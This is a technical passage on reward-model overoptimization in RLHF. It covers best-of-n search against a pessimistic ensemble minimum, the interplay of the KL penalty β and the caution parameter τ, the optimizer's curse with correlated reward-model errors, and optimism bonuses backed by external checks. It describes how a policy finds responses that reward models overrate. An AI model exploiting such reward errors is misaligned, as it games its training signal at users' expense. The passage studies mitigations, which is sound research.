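Coste and colleagues tested this combination, although they presented it as a remedy for overoptimization. In best-of-n runs, they searched as many as 12,500 responses for the one whose lowest score from the ensemble was highest, and the gold score didn't fall. PPO with a cautious ensemble also combines the two attitudes, though less visibly, because a KL penalty already values the base policy's varied responses as a risk seeker would. The penalty's β controls how bold the search is, and τ controls how cautious the reward is. One reason to set them separately is that if they are equal, weakening the KL penalty to search more boldly also makes the reward more cautious.

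The order of the two steps also matters here. If each reward model's top-scoring response is taken from the k responses and the designer then compares these, a response can become a candidate because a single model overrates it. Combining the models' scores cautiously before choosing a response protects best when the minimum is used, because every model then has to overrate the response. As τ grows, the cautious score approaches the mean, and one model's large error can again be enough. Even with the minimum, a long search will find overrated responses if the models make the same errors. By the optimizer's curse, more samples make a shared error more likely to decide the winner, so a larger search needs reward models whose errors are more independent.

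Optimism about disputed responses can make sense when a reliable check follows. Riaz and colleagues gave a bonus to attempts on which five versions of their model disagreed. A program then measured each attempt, so a wrong guess wasted only some computing time. An assistant's user may have no such check, so a disputed answer that deserves the −4 could do harm before anyone corrects the reward model.
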